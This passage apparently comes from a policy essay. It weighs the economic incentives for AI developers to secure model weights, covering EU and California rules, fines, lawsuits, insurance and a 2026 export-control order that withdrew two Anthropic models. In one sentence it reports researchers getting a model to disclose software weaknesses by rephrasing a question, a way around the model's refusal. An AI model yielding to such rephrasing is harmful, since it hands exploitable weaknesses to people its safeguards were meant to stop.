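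The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the buildings and machines that hold them. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Signatories must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including at least outside criminals and insiders, and then meet that goal. This may already go beyond Anthropic's protections, which leave out sophisticated insiders. It is less clear whether companies must name foreign states, because the code refers only to other attackers they should expect.

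The EU can fine developers that break its rules up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $65 billion in revenue, the maximum is about $1.95 billion. A fine that large gives the developer more than enough reason to restrict access to the weights and monitor its network, which cost tens of millions in the earlier example. It would not give a developer enough reason to buy a $10 billion programme, even if the fine were certain every year.

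California's rule covers weights only before release, when the developer has the strongest reason of its own to protect them. The European code also applies after release, but it exempts a model once anyone can download a more capable one. By Raschka's figures, that might take two to six months. A thief might still want the exempt model for hacking, where open models lag further behind.

The fines may matter less than the publicity, because a developer that publishes its security plan gives investors, journalists and rivals a way to notice when it doesn't follow the plan. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out its law to affect AI rules elsewhere in the country and abroad.

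### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the US Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. The department used export controls, which limit sales of sensitive technology to other countries. The models returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis in the legal magazine Lawfare.

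At a yearly revenue of $65 billion, Anthropic sells about $3.4 billion in 19 days. The order must have cost it less than that because customers could still use older models, but even a tenth of that sum would be more than 300 times California's maximum fine. The order also took effect almost at once, without a trial or a victim. Roytburg (2026) suggested in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that investors might not have allowed for such orders when valuing the company at nearly $1 trillion. Any concern among investors seems to have passed, since the company was worth far more by November.

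National-security worries can cost a developer a lot of money, but the threat of a government order encourages better weight security only if that security makes an order less likely. If a developer faces a 20% chance each year of an order that would cost it $3.4 billion, and reaching SL4 would halve that chance, SL4 would cut its expected losses by $340 million a year. The threat gives the developer no reason to spend more on security if the chance would stay at 20% regardless.

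The June order was unrelated to theft. According to media reports, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable 5 to reveal software weaknesses by rephrasing a question, and took their findings to the White House. Anthropic called the weaknesses minor and argued that competing models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find such weaknesses a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. To avoid a similar order, a developer would train its model to refuse more questions or show the model to officials before release, and neither step makes the weights harder to steal.

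The government's reasons were also hard to predict. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, who signed the letter, complained that officials were not open about how they decided. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department, which had labelled it a risk after it refused to allow some military uses of its models. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. A company that expects to be punished for its politics, or because of a competitor's tip (Amazon also sells rival models), will probably spend on lawyers and lobbyists before security.

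Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) puts the bill's threshold for blocking a model at more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A company spokesperson called its contents sensible policies.

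A government order to stop sales after a known theft would be a more direct incentive. If the order stopped all of a developer's sales for six months, the developer would lose about $32.5 billion in revenue. If one theft in four becomes known, that adds about $8 billion to the expected loss. Adding the $5 billion private loss and $12.5 billion from lawsuits brings the total to about $26 billion, which is still less than the $33 billion required for even the cheapest programme against states in the earlier table.

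Such an order would also punish developers for reporting a theft. California requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and the penalty for not reporting is again at most $1 million. A developer that expected to lose billions by reporting would be tempted not to. Under the EU code, signatories are supposed to report serious breaches, including theft of weights, within five days, and the possible fine for breaking the EU's rules is large enough to make not reporting risky.

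Governments could tie the penalty directly to weight security. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes earlier export rules that would have required companies to secure models they stored or trained abroad. The MONITOR Act, one of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If approval depended on SL4, a year's delay to a model that raised sales by 10% would cost the developer about $6.5 billion. A developer with several models waiting could lose more than the programme's $10 billion cost.

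### Before a theft and after one

Fear of a lawsuit can influence a developer before a theft, but only to the extent that the developer expects victims to discover the theft and win in court. Insurance premiums and fines for weak security do not depend on anyone discovering a theft.

| Channel | Does it depend on a theft becoming known? | What it adds now |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits by victims | Yes | Untested for stolen weights |
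| Insurance premiums | No | Little, because cover is small |
| California's fines | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU fines | No | Up to 3% of yearly revenue |
| Orders to withdraw a model | Only if theft is the reason | Possibly billions, with no clear link to weight security |

Channels that work only once a theft is known are weakest against a state that keeps its copy secret, which is also when the developer's own losses are smallest. Channels that work before a theft are better suited to state attackers, but they depend on outsiders being able to judge a developer's security. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. According to Anthropic, RAND's reviewers could not inspect the systems that hold the weights. If the new auditors can, insurers and regulators will have a much better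 basis for charging a careless developer more than a careful one.
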